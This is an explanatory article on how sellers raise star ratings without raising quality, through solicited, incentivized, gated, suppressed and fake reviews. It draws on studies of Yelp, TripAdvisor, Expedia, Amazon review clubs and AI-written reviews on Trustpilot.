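# How sellers raise their ratings without raising quality: fake, paid and solicited reviews

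## How star ratings are made and why sellers try to raise them

A star rating is a score, usually from one to five, that an online platform shows beside a product, restaurant, hotel or app to indicate how much earlier customers liked it. Buyers rely on it when they cannot inspect quality before paying. Platforms rely on ratings too. Valve, which runs the video game store Steam, warns developers that it tends not to promote games with scores under 40%, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu note in *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026).

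A seller whose income depends on the rating can improve the product. The seller can also raise the rating directly by writing or buying reviews, asking for them selectively, or getting rid of bad ones. Economists have studied these practices since the early 2010s, and regulators have begun to write rules against some of them. Developers of AI assistants face a related problem when they train their systems on users' approval.

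### From experiences to a displayed rating

Some customers write about their experiences, and the platform averages their star scores into the displayed rating, which it shows to buyers. Google takes the plain average of all the ratings it has published for a business. Amazon did the same until 2015, when it switched to a machine-learned model that gives some reviews more weight than others, as GeekWire reported in *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings*. Amazon still favors recent reviews and those labeled "verified purchase", which means the reviewer bought the product on Amazon.

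There is a good case for weighting ratings, because reviewers differ in how strict and accurate they are, earlier reviews sway them, and a restaurant can get better or worse over the years. Dai, Jin and Lee built an average that adjusts for these factors on Yelp, the American site for reviews of local businesses. They found that even a simple version was much more informative than the arithmetic mean.

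No weighting scheme, however, gives a platform the opinions of customers who never wrote. For a plain average, the effect of their silence is easy to write down:

displayed mean = Σ r·p(r)·q(r) / Σ p(r)·q(r)

Here r is the number of stars, from one to five, p(r) is the share of all customers who would give r stars, and q(r) is the chance that such a customer posts a review. If q is the same for every r, it cancels out and the displayed mean equals the mean opinion of all customers, but if q varies with r, the two means generally differ. The error that arises when the people who leave reviews differ from customers as a whole is called selection bias.

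Suppose a restaurant serves 1,000 diners, of whom 600 would give it five stars, 300 three stars and 100 one star. Their mean rating would be 4.0. If 2% of the five-star group, 1% of the three-star group and 10% of the one-star group post reviews, the restaurant gets 12 five-star, 3 three-star and 10 one-star reviews, which average 3.16. If the owner persuades 10% of the five-star group to post instead of 2%, the average rises to 4.37, although the food and the other reviews are the same. Neither average matches the diners' mean rating of 4.0.

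Researchers can rarely observe p and q separately, because customers who don't post a review usually leave no record of their opinion. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) uses private ratings from 389,789 hotel guests, whether or not they posted. The hotel group, which had more than 4,000 hotels, surveyed its guests privately, and from 2014 it invited about a quarter of those who answered, chosen at random, to post a public review as well. Among guests who received no invitation, those with a private score of 4 out of 10 or lower made up 5% of the survey takers and 10% of the reviewers. Guests who scored their stay 7 or 8 made up 30% of the customer base but posted at only about half the average rate. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) also found, in more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, that people with extreme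 opinions are more likely to post, which makes the reviews less informative.

The formula holds only if people post the score they privately have in mind, and the hotel data also show that some don't. Uninvited reviewers saw the hotel's existing average before reaching the review form, and they tended to shift their scores toward it. Among guests with a private score of 2 out of 10, 96% of invited reviewers posted the matching single star, compared with 60% of uninvited ones. A seller who raises the average may therefore also raise the scores in some later, honest reviews.

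### What a seller can change

Under the formula, a seller can move the average by changing p, changing q, or adding reviews that reflect no customer's experience.

Changing p means giving customers something they like better. Rating systems exist to encourage this, but sellers can also do it by lowering prices instead of improving quality. Luca and Reshef (2020) followed daily menu prices and ratings on a large ordering platform and found that a 1% price increase lowered the average rating by 3% to 5%. Stars therefore measure something closer to value for money than to quality.

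Changing q means changing who posts. The mildest method is to solicit reviews. A solicited review is one a customer writes because the seller or the platform asked for it. An incentivized review is one a customer writes in return for money, a discount or a free product, where the reward does not depend on what the review says. Either kind can make a rating more accurate if the request brings in customers who would otherwise stay silent. In the hotel data, requests brought in more guests with middling experiences, and the spread of invited reviews came much closer to the spread of private scores. But invited reviews overstated the mean private score by as much as uninvited reviews did.

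In other settings, requests for reviews have been associated with higher scores. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) covers 238,809 reviews at four online retailers. Reviews that customers wrote unprompted averaged 3.88 stars, while those that followed an email request averaged 4.3. It is hard to say which average was closer to the opinion of all buyers, because there is no record of what those who left no review thought. Chen and colleagues studied a review prompt on Steam that appears after about three hours of play. They compared the share of positive reviews just before and just after that point, and found that the gap grew by 6.6 percentage points once Valve introduced the prompt.

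A seller can also use review gating, which means finding out which customers are satisfied and then sending only them to the public review page. In the restaurant example above, gating raised the average from 3.16 to 4.37. Every review in that example is sincere, which makes gating hard to detect from the reviews alone.

In review suppression, the seller or platform collects reviews and then withholds or removes the unfavorable ones. In the formula, this lowers q for low scores, if q stands for the chance that an opinion reaches the page and stays there. Sellers who don't control the page sometimes try to get customers to delete their unfavorable reviews. A writer for Sixth Tone, a news site that covers China, gave a restaurant 3.5 stars. Its staff then offered to refund the meal and begged the writer to delete the review because their pay and monthly bonuses depended on it.

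The remaining method is to add reviews from outside the customer base. A fake review is a review by someone who did not have the experience described, or who was paid on condition that it be positive or negative. By this definition, a person who bought and used a blender but gets the money back only for giving five stars has written a fake review. Fake reviews bypass p and q, since each five-star fake adds five to the sum of stars and one to the count, whatever customers think.

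A buyer who sees 4.4 stars cannot tell which of these methods produced the rating, and often the platform cannot either. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people are rewarded for moving it. How far it applies to star ratings depends on the size of the reward and the cost of each method.

### What a star is worth

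Good restaurants would attract customers even without Yelp, so comparing the revenues of restaurants with high and low ratings doesn't show how much the ratings themselves matter. Two studies got around this problem by using the way Yelp rounded each restaurant's average to the nearest half star. A restaurant with an average of 3.74 showed three and a half stars and one with 3.76 showed four, though the two were about equally good. If the second got noticeably more customers, the likely reason was the extra half star. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because they look for a sudden jump in the outcome at the point where a rule changes the treatment, which here is the displayed rating.

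Luca (2011), in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, applied the design to restaurant revenues from the Washington State Department of Revenue and found that a one-star increase in the Yelp rating raised revenue by 5% to 9%. In the study's main chart, as Mother Jones described it in *Good Reviews are Good for Business*, revenue stays fairly flat as the underlying average rises, then jumps at the rounding point. Ratings affected revenue only at independent restaurants, and chains lost market share as more people used Yelp. Luca interprets reviews as a substitute for older forms of reputation. A traveler already knows what a chain serves but not what an unfamiliar independent restaurant does.

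*Learning from the Crowd* (Anderson and Magruder, 2012) looked at reservations instead of revenue. It combined the Yelp ratings of 328 restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area, based on about 148,000 reviews, with data on whether a diner could still book a table for four on a Thursday, Friday or Saturday evening. An extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often, a relative increase of 49%. *Economists find Yelp significant to restaurants* (Yang, 2012) reports that going from 3 to 3.5 stars raised the chance of selling out at peak times from 13% to 34%, and going from 3.5 to 4 added another 19 points. The effect of an extra half star was not statistically significant for restaurants that appeared in popular guidebooks or newspaper rankings, but it was 27 percentage points for those without such recognition. This fits Luca's result on chains, since in both studies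 the stars mattered where diners had little other information.

The extra half star increased customer numbers by less than it increased sell-outs. According to PhocusWire's *The power of reviews*, it meant perhaps 6% to 8% more customers for the median restaurant, and a 6% rise was worth about $816 a week in pre-tax profit to a typical mid-to-high-end one. Per star, that is roughly twice Luca's estimate. The samples may explain part of the gap, since San Francisco was Yelp's most active market and the reservation data covered only the busiest evenings. PhocusWire also objected that the ratings dated from February 2011 but the reservations from July to October 2010, and that online bookings miss walk-in customers. The mismatch in dates probably doesn't invalidate the result, because putting some restaurants on the wrong side of a rounding point would normally make a jump harder to detect,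 and the data still showed one.

Manipulation is a more serious threat to both studies. If pushy owners used fake reviews to get just over a rounding point, restaurants above it would differ from those below in more than their stars. Anderson and Magruder acknowledged that their results gave owners an incentive to fake reviews, but they tested for this kind of manipulation and did not find it. Their test rules out manipulation concentrated at the rounding points, but fake reviews could still be spread more evenly across the scale.

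Later work mostly agrees that ratings affect trade. Anenberg, Kuang and Kung (2022), in *Social learning and local consumption amenities*, also used a regression discontinuity and found that low Yelp ratings make restaurants more likely to close. *The Effects of Online Review Platforms on Restaurant Revenue* studied the amount of reviewing in Texas instead of the stars. It found that doubling review activity raised the revenue of a high-quality independent restaurant by 5% to 19% and cut that of a low-quality one by a similar amount. A literature review in *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) lists further studies that link ratings to revenue, guest counts, profitability and closures, though many of these are correlations. The main contrary evidence is an industry survey from around 2012, in which only 6% of respondents said that any form of online marketing had influenced them. The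 studies of actual revenue and bookings deserve more weight, because people are not always good judges of what influenced them.

### How many reviews it takes

A restaurant with 10 reviews and an average of 3.2 showed three stars under Yelp's rounding. To show four, it needs an average of 3.75. Five more five-star reviews would raise its total from 32 stars to 57 over 15 reviews, an average of 3.8, while four would leave it at 3.71. A restaurant with 100 reviews and the same starting average needs 44. In general, a restaurant with n reviews and an average of m needs n(T − m)/(5 − T) five-star reviews, rounded up, to reach a target average T, so the number needed grows in proportion to the number of reviews it already has.

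| Existing reviews, averaging 3.2 | Five-star reviews needed to show 3.5 stars | Five-star reviews needed to show 4 stars | One-star reviews to remove to show 4 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 | 44 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 440 | 200 |

Removing a one-star review raises the average more than adding a five-star one, provided the restaurant has enough one-star reviews to remove. This helps explain why staff might plead with a single diner. The average's distance from the rounding point also matters a great deal. At 3.2, even a restaurant with 100 reviews needs only three more five-star reviews to gain the next half star.

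A business with few reviews and an average just below a rounding point is therefore likely to be the most tempted to inflate its rating. If Luca is right about chains, independent businesses are also more likely to be tempted than chains. An owner could find five friends to write reviews in an afternoon. Buying reviews is not expensive. Sellers on Amazon typically refunded the product and sometimes added $5 to $10, according to an article from the American Association for Physician Leadership.

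Luca found that diners respond more strongly to a rating based on more reviews, so the restaurant that needs the fewest fakes to move its average also gains less from each extra star. The gain is also temporary. If new customers keep posting an average of 3.2, two of their reviews are enough to bring the small restaurant back under 3.75. To stay at four stars, it would have to keep adding about 44 fakes for every 100 genuine reviews. Anderson told Yang something similar, adding that diners drawn in by a fake review could post bad reviews of their own. In 2012, Anderson thought manipulation was under control.

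*Promotional Reviews* (2012) compared the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and on Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could. Hotels with a strong incentive to fake reviews had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia. Their neighbors had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, which suggests that some hotels were also faking bad reviews of their competitors.

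## Restaurants posting fake reviews on Yelp

Yelp's software assesses every review and moves those it flags as unreliable to a separate page, linked from the bottom of the restaurant's listing. Yelp calls these reviews "not recommended" and leaves them out of the displayed rating. Researchers usually call them filtered reviews. They stay online, so outsiders can count them, and Luca and Zervas (2016) used them in *Fake It till you make it* to study when restaurants are most likely to cheat.

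"Fake It Till You Make It" (Luca and Zervas, 2016) examined 316,415 reviews of 3,625 restaurants in the Boston area. Yelp had filtered about 16% of the reviews as suspicious. These tended to be more extreme than the others, whether favorable or unfavorable, and they became much more common over time.

### What filtered reviews can measure

Researchers cannot observe which reviews are fake, because a good fake looks like a genuine review. Yelp's filter misses some fakes and hides some honest reviews, so the 16% it filtered is not an estimate of how many reviews are fake. An article from Boston University, where Zervas taught, still reported that at least 16% of the reviews were fake. The Harvard Crimson reported that, according to Zervas, Yelp's own algorithms found one in five submitted reviews to be fake. Luca and Zervas accept in their paper that the true share could be higher or lower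 than 16%.

A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the filter hides a share s of fake reviews and a share t of genuine ones, and that a share φ of all reviews are fake. Then:

share filtered = s·φ + t·(1 − φ)

If the filter hides 80% of fake reviews and 10% of genuine ones, a filtered share of 16% means that about 9% of reviews are fake. If it hides only 50% of fake reviews and 2% of genuine ones, the same share means that about 29% are fake. The filtered share alone is not enough to tell which case is true.

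Luca and Zervas studied changes in fraud rather than its level. Suppose Yelp's filter hides a share s of fake reviews and a share t of genuine ones. In a month when a restaurant receives F fake reviews and G genuine ones, the filter hides sF + tG on average. If the owner gains a stronger reason to cheat, the number of fakes rises by ΔF. As long as genuine reviews arrive at the same rate and the filter works as before, the number of filtered reviews rises by s·ΔF, which is less than ΔF unless the filter catches every fake. If the extra fakes replace genuine reviews one for one, the rise is (s − t)·ΔF, which is smaller still but positive as long as the filter hides fakes more often than genuine reviews. A regression of filtered reviews on the incentive to cheat therefore gives a lower bound on how strongly fraud responds.

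The filter therefore does not have to be very good. One that caught half of all fakes would roughly halve the estimates without reversing them. It is a bigger problem if a restaurant's circumstances also affect how many genuine reviews the filter hides, or how strict the filter is, because some of the measured response will then have nothing to do with fraud.

### When restaurants cheat

Luca and Zervas's main estimates compare each restaurant with itself in different months, so lasting differences between restaurants cannot explain them. When a restaurant received one more one-star review, it had about 0.01 more filtered five-star reviews the following month, an increase of about 10% on the average of 0.1 a month.

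Restaurants' response to bad reviews was tiny in absolute terms. A hundred extra one-star reviews were associated with one extra filtered five-star review, or two extra fakes if the filter caught half of them. Presumably most owners did nothing and a few did quite a lot. Filtered reviews didn't count toward a restaurant's displayed rating, so only the fakes that the filter missed could change it. If the filter caught 80% of fakes, one reached the rating for every four it hid. The estimate is good evidence that bad reviews give owners a motive for fraud, but it is little help in judging how much fraud distorted Boston's ratings.

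Restaurants with few reviews, which need the fewest fake ones to gain a star, were also more likely to cheat. Chain restaurants cheated less than independent ones. In Luca's earlier study, chains' revenue did not depend on their star ratings.

Owners may also post fake negative reviews of their competitors. A restaurant had about 3% more filtered one-star reviews for each additional independent restaurant nearby that served similar food. Such fraud especially weakens the link between rating and quality, because it makes a restaurant's rating depend partly on which restaurants are nearby.

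The effect of positive fakes on that link depends on who posts them, and economic theory had not settled the question. *Promotional Reviews* describes two models from 2006. In Mayzlin's, producers of worse products spend more on fake reviews, and buyers make worse choices as a result. Dellarocas showed that the best producers can instead fake the most, in which case their fakes exaggerate real differences in quality and may even help buyers. The Boston results fit Mayzlin's model better, since fraud rose when a restaurant's reputation was weak. The test is imperfect, because a good restaurant can also have a bad month.

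### Businesses that Yelp caught

These findings assume that filtered reviews are related to fraud. To check this, Luca and Zervas examined 126 businesses that Yelp had caught in stings, in which its staff posed as reviewers for hire. Yelp had filtered 79% of these businesses' reviews, compared with 19% for the average Boston restaurant. (The 19% is higher than the 16% for all reviews because restaurants with few reviews tended to have a larger share filtered.) The businesses caught in the stings also averaged 2.6 stars, compared with 3.5 for Boston restaurants, which supports the finding that a weak reputation encourages fraud.

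The filter hid 79% of the reviews at these businesses. That figure is a weighted average of the share of fakes it hid and the share of genuine reviews it hid, so it can't be larger than both. If the filter hides fakes more often than genuine reviews, it must have hidden at least 79% of the fakes at these businesses. If it hid the same share of fakes in Boston, at most about 20% of the reviews there were fake.

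The comparison with businesses caught in the stings is good evidence that Yelp's filter catches crude fraud, but weaker evidence that it catches careful fraud. A business that advertises for reviewers may end up with a batch of similar reviews from strangers, while an owner who asks a cousin with an old Yelp account is much harder to catch. Yelp may also have looked more closely at the businesses after the stings, which would raise the filtered share even if the software had not recognized the fakes by itself.

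### Honest reviewers whom the filter hides

In *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) compared 707,658 reviews that Yelp recommended with 178,747 that it did not. The median author of a recommended review had written 24 reviews and had 21 friends on the site, compared with two reviews and no friends for the median author of a review that was not recommended.

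The difference remained after Singhal and colleagues adjusted for the review's length, its spelling mistakes, whether it was positive, and a text classifier's estimate of how likely it was to be fake. So it doesn't seem to arise only because newcomers write worse reviews or more fake ones. Among the quarter of reviews by people who had written the least, one more review by the same person was associated with almost double the odds of a recommendation. The increase was 16% in the next quarter and under 2% in the third. A short history on the site seems to count heavily against a reviewer, with the penalty fading after a few reviews.

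The weak point of this audit is its adjustment for fake reviews. The classifier was trained on a different set of reviews and rated almost everything on Yelp as genuine. Either Yelp had already removed most fakes, or the classifier failed to detect them. If it failed, some of the apparent bias against newcomers may be the filter correctly hiding throwaway accounts. Still, more than a few of those newcomers were probably honest.

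This matters for the Boston study because a bad review can prompt honest reviews from newcomers as well as fakes. After a one-star review, an owner may ask satisfied regulars to post. Some will join Yelp to do so, write one glowing review and never return. The filter will probably hide many of those reviews, especially since Yelp discourages businesses from asking for reviews and its software looks for solicited ones. They would appear in the data as extra filtered five-star reviews after a bad one, exactly as fakes would. Luca and Zervas acknowledge that honest solicitation may drive part of their result. The filtered reviews alone do not show how large that part is, so the 0.01 is a lower bound on fraud only if owners' honest requests did not increase.

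Because the filter is secret, nobody outside Yelp can fully rule out another problem. Yelp's engineers could have noticed owners answering bad reviews with fake praise, and made the software stricter with five-star reviews that arrive soon after a one-star review. Filtered five-star reviews would then follow bad reviews more often even if owners' behavior had not changed.

Both objections are weaker against the finding on competitors. An owner who wants bad reviews of a competitor has no honest customers to ask for them. When a new restaurant opens, some diners might compare it with an older one and be disappointed by the older one, but this innocent explanation is less plausible than the one for five-star reviews.

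When a filter relies on a reviewer's history, dishonest reviewers can also try to build a history that will pass. In interviews that Singhal and colleagues cite, one Yelp user said that having a few friends and a few more reviews was enough to escape the filter. Sellers of fake reviews can do this as easily as other users and have more reason to try.

### Hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia

Researchers can look for fraud without judging individual reviews. *Promotional Reviews*, a 2014 hotel study by Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, used a difference between Expedia and TripAdvisor. To review a hotel on Expedia, a person had to have booked at least one night there through the site in the past six months, while TripAdvisor required only an email address. A fake review therefore cost much more to post on Expedia, so a hotel's Expedia reviews could serve as a benchmark for its TripAdvisor reviews.

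The average hotel had 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but the sites attracted different people, so a direct comparison would not work. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore asked whether the gap between the sites was wider for hotels where someone had a stronger incentive to cheat. This is a variant of difference-in-differences, a method that usually compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Here one difference is between sites and the other is between hotels.

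The data covered 2,931 hotels in medium-sized and large American cities in 2011. Having another hotel within half a kilometer raised a hotel's share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, by 1.9 percentage points. The increase over an isolated hotel was 4.7 points when the neighbor was an independent hotel with a small owner. One- and two-star reviews made up 25% of the average hotel's total on TripAdvisor.

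Hotels also seemed to promote themselves. Relative to Expedia, the share of five-star reviews was 2.4 percentage points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points lower for hotels whose owner had several properties than for those with a small owner. For a hotel with the average of 120 reviews, these estimates imply about seven more fake positive reviews at an independent hotel with a small owner than at a chain hotel with a large one. They also imply six more fake negative reviews for a hotel beside such an independent than for an isolated one. Either difference would change a hotel's average rating by roughly a tenth of a star. These estimates compare the hotels with the most and least incentive to cheat, so they don't measure how much the hotels with the least incentive cheated.

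Restaurant chains may cheat less because they gain less from stars, because they have more to lose if the fraud comes out, or both. The result on hotel ownership helps separate these explanations. Guests rarely know who owns a hotel, so a Fairfield Inn belonging to a company with 41 hotels should gain about as much from a better rating as one belonging to the person who runs it. Yet the large owners' hotels had fewer suspicious reviews. Mayzlin and colleagues argue that a fake review benefits one hotel, while exposure hurts all the owner's hotels. They cite the Clare Inn in Ireland, where an executive had solicited positive reviews. TripAdvisor put a public warning on the hotel and also removed reviews from others in the same group, even though they did not share a brand. Another explanation is that small owners keep the profits from cheating, while a large company's employees mostly don't.

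The evidence for attacks on neighbors is stronger than the evidence for self-promotion, because TripAdvisor's users might have liked small independent hotels more than Expedia's users did. Adding controls for characteristics such as age, class and location cut the estimates for self-promotion roughly in half, so controlling for characteristics missing from the data might reduce them further. When the analysis also allowed for differences in taste between the ten largest hotel brands, the effect of being independent was no longer statistically significant, though the effect of ownership remained. The estimates for attacks on neighbors were much more robust. TripAdvisor users in particular have no obvious reason to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door.

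For both the hotels and Boston's restaurants, bad reviews of competitors provide cleaner evidence of faking than praise for one's own business, although such praise is probably the more familiar kind of fake review.

*Promotional Reviews* also gives a reason to think that filters miss careful fraud. People who had posted only once wrote 23% of the TripAdvisor reviews, and these reviews were more extreme than the rest. Yet they showed weaker signs of manipulation, when the signs should have been clearer if fakes came mainly from new accounts. This may be because the sample was smaller or because TripAdvisor removed reviews that hotels disputed. It may also be because sophisticated fakers avoid posting from accounts that look suspicious, in which case the Boston estimates leave out many of their reviews.

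### Whether buyers can allow for fraud

If buyers know that hotels cheat, they can discount what they read. The model in *Promotional Reviews* follows this idea to its conclusion. A hotel can write fake praise for itself, and each additional fake costs more than the last because the risk of exposure grows. The amount that maximizes its profit is:

e = p / (2δt)

Here p is the price, δ is the damage from exposure, and t (not the filter's error rate above) measures how strongly guests prefer one hotel over the other for reasons other than quality. Hotels cheat more when each extra guest is worth more, when exposure does less damage, and when guests switch more easily between hotels.

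Guests in the model know all three quantities, so they work out how much each hotel exaggerates, subtract it from the rating, and make the same choices they would make if no hotel exaggerated. The hotels still cannot stop, because guests would subtract the expected exaggeration from an honest hotel's rating too and underestimate its quality.

Real guests know much less. They usually can't see who owns a hotel, so they don't know how much the owner stands to lose and can't subtract the right amount. If they apply the same discount to every hotel, they will underrate those that cheat little and overrate those that cheat a lot. Even well-informed skepticism therefore leaves some distortion in place and makes honest praise less useful.

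A platform can make fake reviews more expensive by accepting reviews only from confirmed customers, as Expedia did, but it then collects less information. The average hotel in the sample had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor and only 42 on Expedia. Yelp cannot easily copy Expedia because most diners pay the restaurant, not Yelp.

### Yelp's filter and alerts today

Yelp still relies on its filter. The site had collected 330 million reviews by the end of 2025 (Yelp, 2026), up from about 70 million at the time of the Boston study. Yelp's Trust & Safety Report for 2025 gives the following figures for the roughly 22 million reviews that people contributed that year.

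| What happened to the review | Share of reviews contributed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Recommended, and counted in the displayed rating | about 70% |
| Not recommended | 17% |
| Removed by Yelp | 11% |
| Removed by the reviewer | 2% |

The 17% is probably close to Boston's 16% only by coincidence, because it covers all kinds of businesses around the world and Yelp has changed its software many times since the Boston figure was measured. The share of recommended reviews fell from about 78% in 2024 (Yelp, 2025), but this does not necessarily mean that restaurants are cheating more. Yelp closed over 1.3 million accounts in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, mainly because of a wave of scams involving fake airline phone numbers. Closing an account removes its reviews. Yelp also made its software stricter toward reviews that lack detail or suggest a conflict of interest.

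Yelp puts a consumer alert, a public warning, on the pages of businesses it catches manipulating reviews. In 2025 it placed 128 alerts after receiving evidence that someone had offered money or other incentives for writing, changing, preventing or removing reviews. It placed another 363 after finding signs such as many suspicious positive reviews from a single internet address. In 2024 Yelp warned about nearly 550 businesses and introduced a section on business pages that shows past alerts (Yelp, 2025).

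In terms of the hotel model, an alert raises δ, and a public record of past alerts raises it further. But the chance of getting an alert appears to be small. Yelp issued fewer than 500 in a year when it declined to recommend about 3.7 million reviews. Many of those reviews were surely honest, so the two figures don't give the odds of detection. They suggest, though, that for most businesses with a few doubtful reviews, the worst outcome is that Yelp hides them, and an owner who posted a fake can then try again.

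Yelp staff also infiltrate online groups that trade or sell reviews. In 2025 they made over 1,020 reports to other platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. The platforms acted on 60% of them. Yelp closed nearly 2,000 accounts linked to review exchange rings and other suspicious activity. All these figures are Yelp's own, and they include no estimate of how many fakes it missed or how many honest reviewers it filtered by mistake.

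### Reviews written by AI

Language models have made it much easier to write convincing fake reviews, particularly many that don't sound alike. In 2025, Yelp filtered nearly 500,000 suspected AI-written reviews, a little over 2% of all contributions. The Transparency Company, which makes software to detect fake reviews, began to see AI-written reviews in large numbers in mid-2023, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* Its 2024 report was based on 73 million reviews. The accuracy of such counts depends on the detector used.

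An AI-written review isn't necessarily fake. Yelp forbids reviewers to use any outside AI tools, so a diner who has a chatbot tidy up an honest review breaks the rules. Yelp's half million probably includes some of these diners, along with people who never visited the business.

Nobody has shown that detectors can reliably pick out AI-written reviews from their text. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, describe the research as mixed. Some studies find that AI-written reviews are easier to read but less specific and less emotional. In others, people and advanced language models had difficulty telling them from human ones. Many of these studies use reviews that the researchers generated with AI, which may not resemble what a dishonest seller would post. Newer models may also write differently from older ones.

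Research on fake reviews written by people had the same problem. *Promotional Reviews* discusses an experiment by Ott and colleagues, who paid people online to write fake hotel reviews and found that the fakes included less detail about the hotels' layout. But these writers had never been to the hotels, and an employee who wrote a fake review would know the layout well.

Lerman and colleagues studied fake reviews on Trustpilot, a site for reviews of companies, without classifying texts. Their design resembles that of the hotel study, which Dover also worked on. Trustpilot marks some reviews as verified because it can link them to a confirmed transaction or experience. Better language models should make it easier to post fake unverified reviews but affect verified reviews much less. The researchers compared the two kinds in the week before and the week after ten dates on which OpenAI released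 models or cut prices, using 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024.

After these dates, the average rating of unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified reviews. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models drove the effect rather than price cuts, which is plausible because generating text was already cheap. At OpenAI's March 2023 prices, a review of average length, about 33 words, cost well under a tenth of a cent to generate.

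Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies were using AI mainly to attack competitors. They add that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise, which would leave mostly the attacks visible. Angry customers may also have used each new model to help them write genuine complaints, as unverified reviews were already about a full star lower than verified ones. The texts of unverified reviews did not become measurably more alike after the releases, though they might have if many had come from the same model.

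The effect is also much too small to use as an estimate of how common AI-written reviews are. It measures only the immediate response to each release, among reviews that Trustpilot had not removed. A company that used AI steadily in both years would hardly affect it. Lerman and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from their data what share of Trustpilot's reviews AI wrote.

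## Amazon reviews written in exchange for free products

Until October 2016, Amazon allowed sellers to give people free or discounted products in return for reviews. Amazon's *Update on customer reviews* explains that this was the only exception to a ban on paying for reviews, and that reviewers had to disclose what they had received. The reward did not depend on what they wrote, so these were incentivized reviews rather than fake ones. Amazon thought such reviews could help new products, which have trouble attracting buyers until someone has reviewed them.

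### How review clubs worked

Most of these reviews came through review clubs, websites independent of Amazon that matched sellers with reviewers. My Money Blog's *Snagshout* describes how a typical club worked. The club gave a member a code that cut the price of a $20 product to $1 or $2. The member bought the product on Amazon, tried it and posted an honest review, which had to include a statement such as "received this product at a discount in exchange for a review". The member could not claim another discount until the club had checked that the review was live.

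*Trojan Horses in Amazon's Castle* (Jamshidi, Rejaie and Li, 2018) studied 100,086 disclosed incentivized reviews and found that 80% of the products cost less than $25. A person had to write many reviews to gain much, and some did. In *Data Science of Reviews* (Noonan, 2016), people who had written at least one incentivized review had written 232 reviews on average, compared with 31 for everyone else.

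Amazon withheld its "verified purchase" label from reviewers who had received a large enough discount. Only 4% of the incentivized reviews that Noonan examined had the label, compared with nearly 75% of the others. Amazon's rating formula favored verified purchases, so incentivized reviews probably counted for less than other reviews in the displayed rating.

### Why the reviews lean positive

Clubs asked for honest opinions, but sellers chose which products to offer and often who received them. Sellers had little reason to give away products they expected people to dislike. In *Disclosure in Incentivized Reviews*, Park, Shin and Xie (2023) interviewed active incentivized reviewers, who said that companies approached people whose past reviews suggested the next one would be positive and informative. Sellers were therefore raising q, the chance of posting in the formula for the displayed mean,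 for customers likely to give high scores.

Both sellers and reviewers knew that sellers could read a reviewer's old reviews. A reviewer who panned one free product might not be offered another, so reviewers who wanted more had a reason to be generous even if the seller didn't mention stars.

People also tend to repay gifts. *Effects of a Platform-Initiated Reviewer Incentive Program* cites earlier research in which free products from sellers led people to give higher ratings and made negative feedback less likely.

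Ratings also partly reflect value for money, so a kettle that disappoints at $20 may get a high score from a reviewer who paid $1, even though people reading the review will pay $20. Jamshidi and colleagues add that incentivized reviewers often ignore how a product holds up over time and what it is like to return it.

Disclosure might make reviewers more careful, since readers know about the conflict of interest. Park, Shin and Xie cite psychological research suggesting that disclosure can also increase bias. Reviewers may feel less guilty about a biased review once they have disclosed the free product, or may exaggerate to make up for readers' skepticism. The Amazon data cannot show how often either happened.

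### ReviewMeta's count

ReviewMeta, Noonan's website for checking Amazon reviews, searched more than seven million reviews for wording that disclosed a free or discounted product. Reviews with such wording averaged 4.74 stars, compared with 4.36 for the rest, according to EcommerceBytes' *Compensated Amazon Reviewers Can't Help Bias* (2016). Reviewers who got free or discounted products were also one-twelfth as likely as others to give one star.

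A difference of 0.38 stars can move a product well up the rankings because Amazon's ratings cluster near the top. ReviewMeta put a rating of 4.36 at the 54th percentile and one of 4.74 at the 94th. But a product would gain the full 0.38 stars only if all its reviews were incentivized. If 30% were, its simple average would rise by about 0.11 stars.

Noonan compared incentivized and non-incentivized reviews for each of 251 products, to check whether sellers had just offered their better products through review clubs. The incentivized reviews had the higher average rating for 86% of the products.

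This count comes from a private website and did not adjust for who wrote the reviews or when. The technology site BGR called the method "perhaps questionable" because it relied on an algorithm that searched for certain wording. Searching by wording is more reliable than that suggests, because people have little reason to claim a free product they never received. Jamshidi and colleagues, who ran a similar search, had to exclude only 30 reviews that complained about other people's incentives. The method does miss people who hid their reward and counts their reviews as ordinary, which probably makes the difference look smaller.

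ReviewMeta's data are less reliable on how common incentivized reviews were. These reviews made up 30% of the reviews it collected, and Noonan reported that they had been a majority of new reviews since February 2016. Amazon called them a "tiny fraction" of its reviews. Park, Aziz and Lee (2022), in *Do Incentivized Reviews Poison the Well?*, trained a language model to recognize disclosures and found them in only 0.3% of reviews.

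| Source | Reviews covered | Share that disclosed an incentive |
|---|---|---|
| ReviewMeta, reported by BGR | 7 million in the site's own collection | 30% |
| Park, Shin and Xie | 654,463, for products with at least one incentivized review by a top-ranked reviewer | 37% |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | 3.8 million, for bestsellers in electronics and health | 2.6% |
| Park, Aziz and Lee | 2.4 million from the weeks before the ban | 0.3% |

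The choice of products explains much of the disagreement, and none of these figures is a good estimate for Amazon as a whole. Park, Shin and Xie deliberately chose products with incentivized reviews, and ReviewMeta's collection may have included many suspicious products because shoppers could submit the ones they wanted checked. Timing also matters, because Amazon began deleting disclosed reviews after it banned them in October 2016. Jamshidi and colleagues collected theirs that December, and Park, Aziz and Lee used a public dataset that runs to October 2018, so Amazon may have deleted many of the disclosed reviews before either group could count them.

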